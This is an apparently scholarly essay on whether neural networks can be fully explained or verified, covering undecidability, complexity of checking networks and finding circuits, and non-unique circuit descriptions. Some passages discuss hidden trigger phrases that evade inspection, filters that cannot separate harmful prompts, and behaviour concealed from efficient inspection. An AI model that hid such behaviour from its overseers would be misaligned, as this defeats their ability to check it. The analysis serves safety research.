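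Another of Rao's results is wrong as stated. Rao claims that for random functions with yes-or-no answers, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must fail on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could store three-quarters of the table and answer "no" to everything else. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining inputs, or an eighth of the total. The bound does hold for explanations shorter than about a sixth of the table. So even when a function is random, explanations can become steadily more accurate as they get longer.

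For small networks, the length of an exact description depends heavily on the task. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network exactly into a list of if-then rules. For a network trained on census income data, the list had 12,802 rules, while memorising every distinct positive example in the training data would have taken only 1,793. For a network trained on nursery school applications, the list had 280 rules, compared with 6,663 for memorising. The nursery data came from a decision model that people had written down, which probably explains the short list. The first few rules in a list captured most of the accuracy, so most of the rules added only the last few percentage points.

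Language models store many facts that do not follow from one another, so an exact description of a model would probably be long. The way a model looks up those facts might still be simple, just as one sentence explains how to use a telephone directory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation of a network should show how it generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases. By that standard, a description can leave out most memorised facts. This is reasonable for science but risky for safety. If a model has memorised a rare phrase that changes its behaviour, an account of its general mechanisms could omit that phrase, which an inspector would need to know about.

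### The "dark matter" of rare features

Rare facts are also hard to find. Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah discusses an autoencoder that found 13 million features in a version of Claude. Some corresponded to neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. Olah concluded that the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found, or more than a billion.

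Olah calls the missing features a kind of "dark matter". They may be the vast majority, yet too rare to pick out in practice. He adds that each matters less because it seldom comes up, and that the outcome depends on whether researchers can make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

Ball quotes this passage to support his view that researchers will discover parts of networks that have no rational explanation. Olah's concern is almost the reverse, that a feature for a particular coffee shop would be easy to understand but hard to find. A researcher who already has a coffee shop in mind can look for its feature directly, with paired passages like Henry's, but this doesn't help with features that nobody thinks to look for.

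### Does power require illegibility?

Wolfram argues that an understandable system has to be reducible, so it cannot use the full power of computation, and he thinks it unlikely that machine learning could have succeeded under that constraint. Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that human-readable rules fully described a language model. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that rules cannot capture whatever makes language models better.

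The proof fails because it assumes that the expert systems people managed to write are the only ones possible. Specialists could not dictate everything they knew, but a set of rules that matches a language model may still exist. The rule lists that *NN2Rules* extracts from small networks are exactly as accurate as those networks. If "human-readable" also means short enough for a person to understand, the argument is the same as the one about incompressibility.

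Cheng's second reason is that skill involves many variables that continuously affect one another, while rules and language are discrete. But physicists routinely describe continuous, interacting systems with equations. Digital networks are also not truly continuous, and Wolfram found that a small one still worked after he rounded its weights to discrete levels.

Computing power alone does not make a network illegible. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents hand-built networks that can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, and every weight in them has a known function. Such a network could run rule 30, so people can fully understand a machine that performs an irreducible computation. This does not make trained networks legible. According to the paper, a network that learned the same function by gradient descent might have its neurons shuffled,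 rescaled and entangled.

The weaker claim that legible systems may be less efficient still stands. Wolfram's legible arrays were larger than the tangled ones that did the same job, and a legible language model might likewise have to be bigger or slower than an ordinary one of equal ability. That would matter a great deal to companies, but it would not make legible models impossible.

Lillicrap and Kording imagine an "intermediate language" in which engineers could write a powerful image recogniser or Go program without training it. Finding such a language would refute even the strong claim. A more modest test would be to work out what one part of a language model does, write that as ordinary code, and replace that part's weights with the code. If the model then did as well as before on new text, the claim would be false for that part. If such replacements kept making models worse no matter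 how detailed the code became, the claim would look much more plausible.

### Which descriptions are in doubt

Of the five kinds of description, the weights and code exist for any network, however irregular, and so do exact translations into algebra or logic. Incompressibility makes a short, exact description of a large language model unlikely. Irreducibility is mainly a challenge to mechanistic description. It gives some reason to expect that parts of a network will resist explanation, but no good reason to expect that all of them will.

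A system can meet a specification even when its mechanism is irregular. In Wolfram's arrays of AND and XOR operations, white cells count as 0, and both operations return 0 when their inputs are 0. An all-white row therefore leads to another all-white row, whatever arrangement of operations the mutations have produced.

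## What undecidability and computational complexity rule out

A one-line proof shows that an all-white row stays white in Wolfram's arrays. But the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no method can settle questions like this for every program. Some papers from 2026 argue from Rice's theorem and similar results that nobody can ever certify an advanced AI system as safe. The theorems are correct, but they concern methods that must work for every possible system, and a company or regulator usually needs an answer about one particular system.

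### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, a program could run that algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it loops.

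Rice extended this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a certain forbidden word. To find out whether program M stops on input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w, discards M's output, and then prints the forbidden word. The new program prints the word exactly when M stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether M stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. The same construction works for other properties, with a different last step.

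The theorem covers only what a program does, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Anyone can check a property of the program's description, such as having at most 100 internal states, by reading the description.

The proof also needs programs with no limit on their steps or memory. One pass through a language model has a fixed number of steps. Running the model on all roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens would settle any question about its next-token predictions on them. Such questions are therefore decidable, but this method is infeasible because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

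An agent that runs code, saves files and keeps working indefinitely is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers. But a closed machine with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or started to repeat itself. The theorem therefore applies strictly only if the agent can keep acquiring memory. A machine of fixed size can be checked in principle, but the check may require too much computation to be practical.

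### From every system to this one

Undecidability applies to a whole class of programs. Whether one particular program ever prints the forbidden word is decidable, because either the algorithm that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct. The hard part is finding out which, and Rice's theorem does not show that this is impossible. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia proved that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification.

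Some individual programs do have properties that cannot be proved. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For example, a program can search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but nobody can prove from those axioms alone that it never stops. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some AI systems may be safe without being provably safe. That is right, but it gives no reason to think that designers who want a safety proof will end up with such a system.

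An obvious objection to Rice's theorem is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita attributes this objection to Melo and colleagues (2025), who would restrict advanced AI to machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita answers it with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Merrill and Sabharwal use first-order logic to describe texts, but it can describe other structures too.

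This proof also starts from the halting problem. A sentence can describe a grid that records a machine's memory at each step, and can require that the machine starts correctly, follows its rules and eventually stops. Some finite grid satisfies the sentence exactly when the machine halts. If the machine runs forever, the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures, so an algorithm that listed the sentences true in all finite structures would eventually list it. Running the machine alongside that algorithm would solve the halting problem, because the run would show if the machine halts and the list would show if it never does.

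Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them, but concedes that exhaustive search decides the question for any one fixed structure. A company that runs a model on known machines needs an answer for only one configuration. Even a claim about all finite configurations may have an easy proof. For instance, the argument about white rows covers Wolfram's arrays of every width.

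Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-improving system may become something its certificate does not cover. The paper models self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule preserves a given property. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

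That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the property is "always gives an answer" and all answers are whole numbers from 0 up. Under the rule, if the current version answers 0 to the input 0, the next version never answers anything. Otherwise, the next version adds 1 to every answer. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes some programs lose the property. But a program that answers 1 to everything becomes one that answers 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every step, and it is easy to prove that it will always answer. Anyone who knows that the current version always answers can run it once, on the input 0, to find out whether the next version will too.

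Designers can also restrict which changes a system may make. In proof-carrying code, new code must come with a proof that it is safe, which a simple checker verifies. The checker will reject some safe changes because nobody has found a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts this as a sacrifice, but it is a reasonable one when a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection. Rice's theorem rules out checkers that always give an answer and are never wrong, but it allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

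Großmann (2026) makes a more cautious case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program and NP-hard for simpler networks. Großmann also cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann accepts that the verification results concern worst cases, but argues that this is the right standard for general guarantees, which must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

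A "general" guarantee can cover every input to one model or every possible model. A guarantee about one model has to cover that model's most difficult inputs, but it does not have to cover the most difficult models. Ball and colleagues show that input filters cannot protect some possible models, but a developer would still have to find out whether its own model is one of them. Worst-case models are more relevant when somebody may have built a model to defeat inspection.

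### Why checking a finite network is hard

Decidable questions can still take too long to answer. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, which is equivalent to P not being equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

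In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of networks made from max(0, …) neurons is NP-complete, a result that Großmann also cites. The reason is that such a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each with three parts joined by "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Suppose two of the conditions are "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, two neurons can test them:

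c₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

c₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The first neuron outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 0, the only way to violate the first condition. The second outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. A network that adds up the outputs of one such neuron per condition outputs the number of violated conditions. A few more neurons can penalise inputs between 0 and 1. The property "the output is never 0" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. With 300 inputs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try. A fast method for checking every network would also solve every such puzzle.

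This network also shows that describing a mechanism is different from checking a property. Each hidden neuron tests one condition, and the output counts the failures. That mechanistic description is complete and easy to follow, but it gives no quick way to tell whether the output ever reaches 0. The result of Katz and colleagues therefore doesn't count against mechanistic descriptions, but it does mean that a safety property may be hard to verify even with one.

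NP-hard problems can have easy cases. SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles of this kind, routinely handle industrial problems with millions of variables. A trained network does not encode such a puzzle unless someone designed it to, and researchers have proved properties of particular networks.

Designers can also choose networks that are easy to check. If a network has no negative weights, raising an input can never lower the output, so the highest output over a range of inputs comes when every input is at its maximum. One run on those maximum inputs is enough to check that the output never exceeds a limit over that range. However, such a network cannot compute XOR, because XOR's output falls when the first input is 1 and the second rises from 0 to 1.

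### The cost of finding circuits

Researchers who want a mechanistic description also face a search problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats a circuit as a set of neurons and works out how hard it is to find different kinds of circuit in ordinary layered networks.

A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the full network when it runs alone. It is local if this holds for given inputs, and global if it holds for all possible inputs. In the XOR network, y = h₁ − 2h₂, so h₁ alone is a local sufficient circuit for the inputs 1 and 0, where both it and the full network output 1. It is not global, because for the inputs 1 and 1 it outputs 2 instead of 0. A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks them all.

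Researchers would like a sufficient circuit with no unnecessary neurons. A more modest goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential, because removing it changes the output. The other neurons may be unnecessary.

| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a chosen size | NP-complete | Believed to be harder still |
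| A necessary circuit below a chosen size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open question |
| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Polynomial time | Open question |

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because the order in which neurons are deleted hardly matters. A researcher starts with the full network and deletes neurons one at a time until the output for the chosen input changes. The circuit that remained just before the last deletion is quasi-minimal, since the last neuron deleted was essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit may require comparing a vast number of combinations, because a neuron that looks dispensable at first may become essential once its backup is deleted.

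Global circuits are harder because checking one is itself a search through all possible inputs for a mismatch with the model. To check a local circuit, a researcher only has to run it on the given inputs and compare its outputs with the model's. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains what interpretability researchers call "illusions", circuits that match the model on a test dataset but fail elsewhere.

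Adolfi and colleagues also use their results to explain the behaviour of a popular automated method for finding circuits. The method, from Conmy and colleagues (2023), removes a network's components one at a time and leaves each one out if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They therefore expect its circuits to contain superfluous parts and to vary from task to task, as experiments have found.

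Most of the tasks that are hard in general seem to stay hard even when the network has few layers and several of its other features are small. One exception is checking whether a chosen group of neurons is redundant for a given input. This problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means its running time grows explosively only with a quantity that may be small in practice, in this case the size of the group. For a group of 10 neurons, there are 1,024 combinations to remove, however large the rest of the network is.

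Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out five kinds of fast approximation for finding the smallest sufficient circuits, necessary circuits and sets of neurons to remove. These include methods that get within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, and randomised methods that are right with high probability. But the paper's definitions require a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly. Researchers usually accept a circuit that comes close on most inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues leave that kind of approximation to future work.

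The difficulty of explaining a prediction depends on exactly what the explanation must guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies "sufficient reasons", sets of input features that keep a prediction the same, with at least a chosen probability, when the other features vary. Finding a reason with no superfluous features for a single prediction is NP-hard. If the probability is instead averaged over a fixed dataset, the task takes polynomial time, even for neural networks, because adding a feature to the set never lowers the average, so features can safely be dropped one by one. The resulting guarantee covers only that dataset. Averaging also allows a fast method for approximating the smallest possible set, with a guaranteed bound on how far the answer is from the best, whereas no bounded approximation is possible for single predictions.

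Trained networks might also be much easier to analyse than the worst cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful or that disagree with one another. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a method can fail even when the search isn't hard, if the method is poor or the network has no small circuit for the task. They recommend looking for structure in trained networks that algorithms can exploit, and for circuits that are useful and take little computation to find. Developers could also create such structure, as OpenAI did when it forced most of a small model's weights to zero.

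### Transformers that can count very high

The results on circuits concern simple layered networks, which are one component of a transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a whole transformer, in a simplified form that reads a text and answers yes or no. Its attention is "unique-hard", meaning that at each position it copies information from the single highest-scoring position instead of blending information from several.

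They ask whether any text gets a yes from the model. If "yes" means that the model does something forbidden, this is a basic safety question. They prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP.

The reason is that a small transformer can be built to accept only extremely long texts. One example accepts only texts that count upwards in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a symbol after each number. Each number and its symbol form a block, so a text with four-digit numbers must have 16 blocks, and one with N-digit numbers must have 2ᴺ. The blocks can represent a computer's memory cells, and a text can record every step of the computer's run. With that much memory, a run can last for about 2 to the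 power 2ᴺ steps. When N is 10, that number has 309 digits, and the shortest accepted text may contain about that number of symbols.

No real model accepts a prompt that long. If prompts are limited to 1,000 tokens, anyone who guesses a forbidden prompt can confirm it by running the model once, so the problem is in NP. It is still believed to be hard in the worst case, but no one has proved it.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also translate transformers into linear temporal logic, whose sentences state what holds earlier or later in a text, such as "every b comes right after an a". Every transformer of the kind they study has an equivalent sentence, but for some, even the shortest one is exponentially longer than the transformer. The transformers in the proof are still comprehensible, because they work by checking a counter, which takes only a few words of English to explain.

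### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness leaves open how slow the best algorithms must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It states that for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest inputs. Researchers then derived many other lower bounds from it.

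OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm and a computer-checked proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in the algorithm's running time as 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n / √log n. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. An internal Claude model found another refutation, which appears in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A month later, Cook reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

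The fraction shrinks so slowly that the result has no practical use for checking networks. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods in today's SAT solvers.

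The theoretical change is larger. The network that counts violated conditions has one input for each variable in the puzzle, so if ETH had been true, every general method for checking networks would have had a running time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Because ETH is false, that argument no longer holds. Its conclusion could still be right, since many networks do not correspond to 3-SAT puzzles of similar size, and the new algorithm does not speed up every NP problem. Fortnow notes, for example, that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

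The results of Katz and colleagues, the NP-hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues, and the EXPSPACE result do not depend on ETH. The first two show that a fast algorithm for the tasks they cover would prove that P equals NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

The fixed-parameter results rest on a different assumption. The standard example is the k-clique problem, which is to find k people among n who all know one another. Trying every group takes about nᵏ steps. A fixed-parameter algorithm's running time could grow very quickly with k, but the power of n would have to stay the same for every k. No one has found such an algorithm for k-clique, and finding one would give fixed-parameter algorithms for every problem in a large class, W[1]. Researchers therefore assume that some problems in W[1] have no such algorithm, written FPT ≠ W[1]. When Adolfi and colleagues call a task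 W[1]-hard, they mean that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would refute this assumption.

ETH used to support the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. As Computational Complexity explains, ETH implies that the exponent of n in the running time for k-clique must grow in proportion to k, which would rule out any fixed-parameter algorithm. With ETH refuted, this proof no longer works. But the refutation does not supply a fixed-parameter algorithm for k-clique, so FPT ≠ W[1] may still be true, and the W[1]-hardness proofs remain valid. Researchers also use the assumption without mentioning ETH. Two months before the refutation, Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, pointed out an error in an algorithm published in 2015 and added that any algorithm with the claimed speed would imply FPT = W[1].

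The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch gives two main reasons for believing that P is not equal to NP. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. Gasarch finds the second reason more convincing. Both reasons have counterparts for FPT ≠ W[1], but ETH had also looked safe after years of failed attempts to refute it.

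## Whether a network has only one correct description

Even if researchers have enough computing power to find a circuit, other circuits may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to interpretability, calling the explanation of a network identifiable if only one explanation meets a fixed set of standards.

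### Different weights, same function

Some non-uniqueness is harmless. In the two-neuron XOR network, h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. Listing the hidden neurons in the opposite order, with their weights, changes the file but not the function. So does doubling the weights and bias that feed h₂ and halving the weight on its output:

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

y = h₁ − h₂

Any positive factor works in place of 2. Reordering alone gives a layer of 1,000 neurons about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent versions. These differences don't matter for a mechanistic description, because h₂ still measures how far the total exceeds 1, just in different units.

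Separately trained networks can even learn different algorithms for the same task, as some have for modular addition, but each network could still have a single correct description. It is harder to determine whether one network with fixed weights can have several correct descriptions.

### Two readings of one network

The blog post *Paper Spotlight* gives an example of a network with three hidden neurons, whose outputs are always close to 0 or 1. Neuron h₁ copies the input x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and h₃ is on only when both inputs are on. The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is more than ½, so it computes XOR. Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, explain how it does this.

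Alice splits the sum into (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃). The first bracket is 1 when x₁ is on without x₂, and the second when x₂ is on without x₁. She concludes that the output neuron is an OR gate.

Bob adds 1 to both sides of the condition and splits the sum into (1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃), which must now be more than 1½. His brackets stand for "not both" and "at least one", so he concludes that the output neuron is an AND gate.

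Experiments on the hidden neurons are also consistent with both accounts. Setting h₁, h₂ and h₃ to 1, 1 and 0 turns on both of Alice's signals at once, which no input can do, and the network outputs 1, as an OR gate should. Setting them to 1, 0 and 1 turns off both of Bob's signals, and the network outputs 0, as an AND gate should.

Alice and Bob divide the same sum in different ways, and both would accept the undivided sum as a description. They disagree only about which combinations of neurons should be named, so *Paper Spotlight* goes too far in concluding that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective.

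### Counting the rivals

Méloux and colleagues searched for rival explanations in networks small enough for them to list every candidate. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, although a diagram in the paper gives the number as 25.

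The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The team tried two algorithms, Alice's and Bob's, and searched for groups of neurons that could represent each one's intermediate values. A match counted only if it perfectly predicted the network's output whenever the team replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another input. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

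Larger networks had more competing descriptions. As the team increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

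These totals probably exaggerate the problem. If a circuit is perfect, adding a neuron that has no effect produces another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a bad interpretation. When the team trained networks to compute up to four gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but choosing the simplest or sparsest still left more than one.

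### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several for the same task and compare them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five small Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The models had to copy a sequence, predicting "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using common and rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search method seems to have picked different versions of one mechanism.

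*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small, an older language model. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published circuit-finding software and summarised each resulting circuit in a standard statement of its size and the layers it mainly used. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Unlike the Pythia circuits, the GPT-2 small circuits did not behave alike when Mahale tested them.

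Part of this disagreement arises because the settings included four measures of a circuit's success. Researchers who use different measures are partly answering different questions, whereas identifiability assumes a fixed standard. But 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only circuits found with the same measure.

Sometimes there are several circuits because the model has backups. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied three small language models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of a group of 12 neurons with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, and the models often gave that step as their answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's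 preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

A complete description of such a model would include both subsets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about two parallel pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit with only one of the pathways, whichever it is, passes the usual test. If the description must also predict what happens when researchers intervene on single components, only one description remains.

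### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

The most developed test of this kind comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's intermediate values has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks the left pair and the right pair, then compares the results.

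Suppose only the right pair matches, so the answer is "no". Replacing the algorithm's result for the right pair with "different", taken from another input, changes the answer to "yes". Researchers can make the same swap in the network by copying over the activations they think carry this result from its run on that other input. If they are right, the network's answer should also change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

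This test requires a mapping that specifies which activations correspond to which values. Geiger and colleagues report that no groups of individual neurons in a trained network matched this algorithm. They found a match when they rotated the space of activations, which means looking at weighted sums of neurons, as Alice did with h₁ − h₃.

### With a free choice of mapping, any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under a few further assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Most importantly, the proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.

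The proof works because the activations then identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and set the activations so that the network produces that output. Because the mapping itself performs the algorithm's computation, the match is not evidence of how the network computes. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection to early theories of computation, which set so few conditions on mappings that almost any physical system could count as running any program.

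Sutter and colleagues found the problem in experiments too. They tested Pythia models with random weights on a task the models cannot do. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With a complicated mapping, the untrained models still matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of swaps.

### Ways to rule out bad matches

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as weighted sums. In the mango task, these mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in a simple form, which may not always be true.

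Simple mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the false rule that masculine subjects in English take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". They found a linear mapping that made a Pythia model seem to use this rule by connecting a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

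Their other example is more worrying because a researcher might well believe it. A similar mapping seemed to show the step in which Llama 3.1 8B carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. But when the team removed the two dimensions the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions, though other components may have compensated.

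Another remedy is to prefer short descriptions. Including the mapping's length in the count penalises a mapping that is itself a large neural network. Preferring short descriptions cannot settle every case, since Alice's and Bob's accounts are about equally long. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Researchers can also test a match on new inputs. In the mango task, the complicated mapping failed on names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues think that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which mappings to allow. However, the false grammar rule passed on new sentences of the same kind, so the new inputs or interventions must differ enough from the original ones to expose a bad match.

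Finally, researchers could accept several descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. This comparison fits Alice and Bob well, because their accounts are easy to translate into each other, but it fits Mahale's circuits poorly, because "mainly early layers" and "mainly late layers" are not equivalent.

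### What non-uniqueness threatens

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability has a single target, which they call the "ur-explanation". This is an idealised account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They judge a description's explanatory faithfulness against this account by comparing the description's steps with the model's activations.

But matching steps to activations requires a mapping, so this standard also depends on which mappings are allowed. Alice's and Bob's signals both match their network's activations exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows, what they want to use it for and how precise it has to be. A network may therefore carry out one computation that people can describe correctly in several ways.

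If a network can have several correct descriptions, that mainly casts doubt on claims to have found *the* mechanism behind a behaviour, especially when the evidence is one circuit from one method. It is safer to claim that a description correctly predicts what the network does on certain inputs and under certain interventions.

Prediction and control do not require a unique description. Alice and Bob predict the same outputs, and Yavuz could change a model's answer using one set of neurons even if others would also have worked. Removing a behaviour is harder, because someone who disables one pathway may leave a backup in place. Even if every known description agreed, they could all be missing something, since cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a network can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

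## Small networks described in full, and proofs about them

Most networks probably contain no deliberately hidden behaviour, and researchers have described a few small ones in great detail. The best-known one does addition.

### Adding on a circle

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised these but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the rest right too. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

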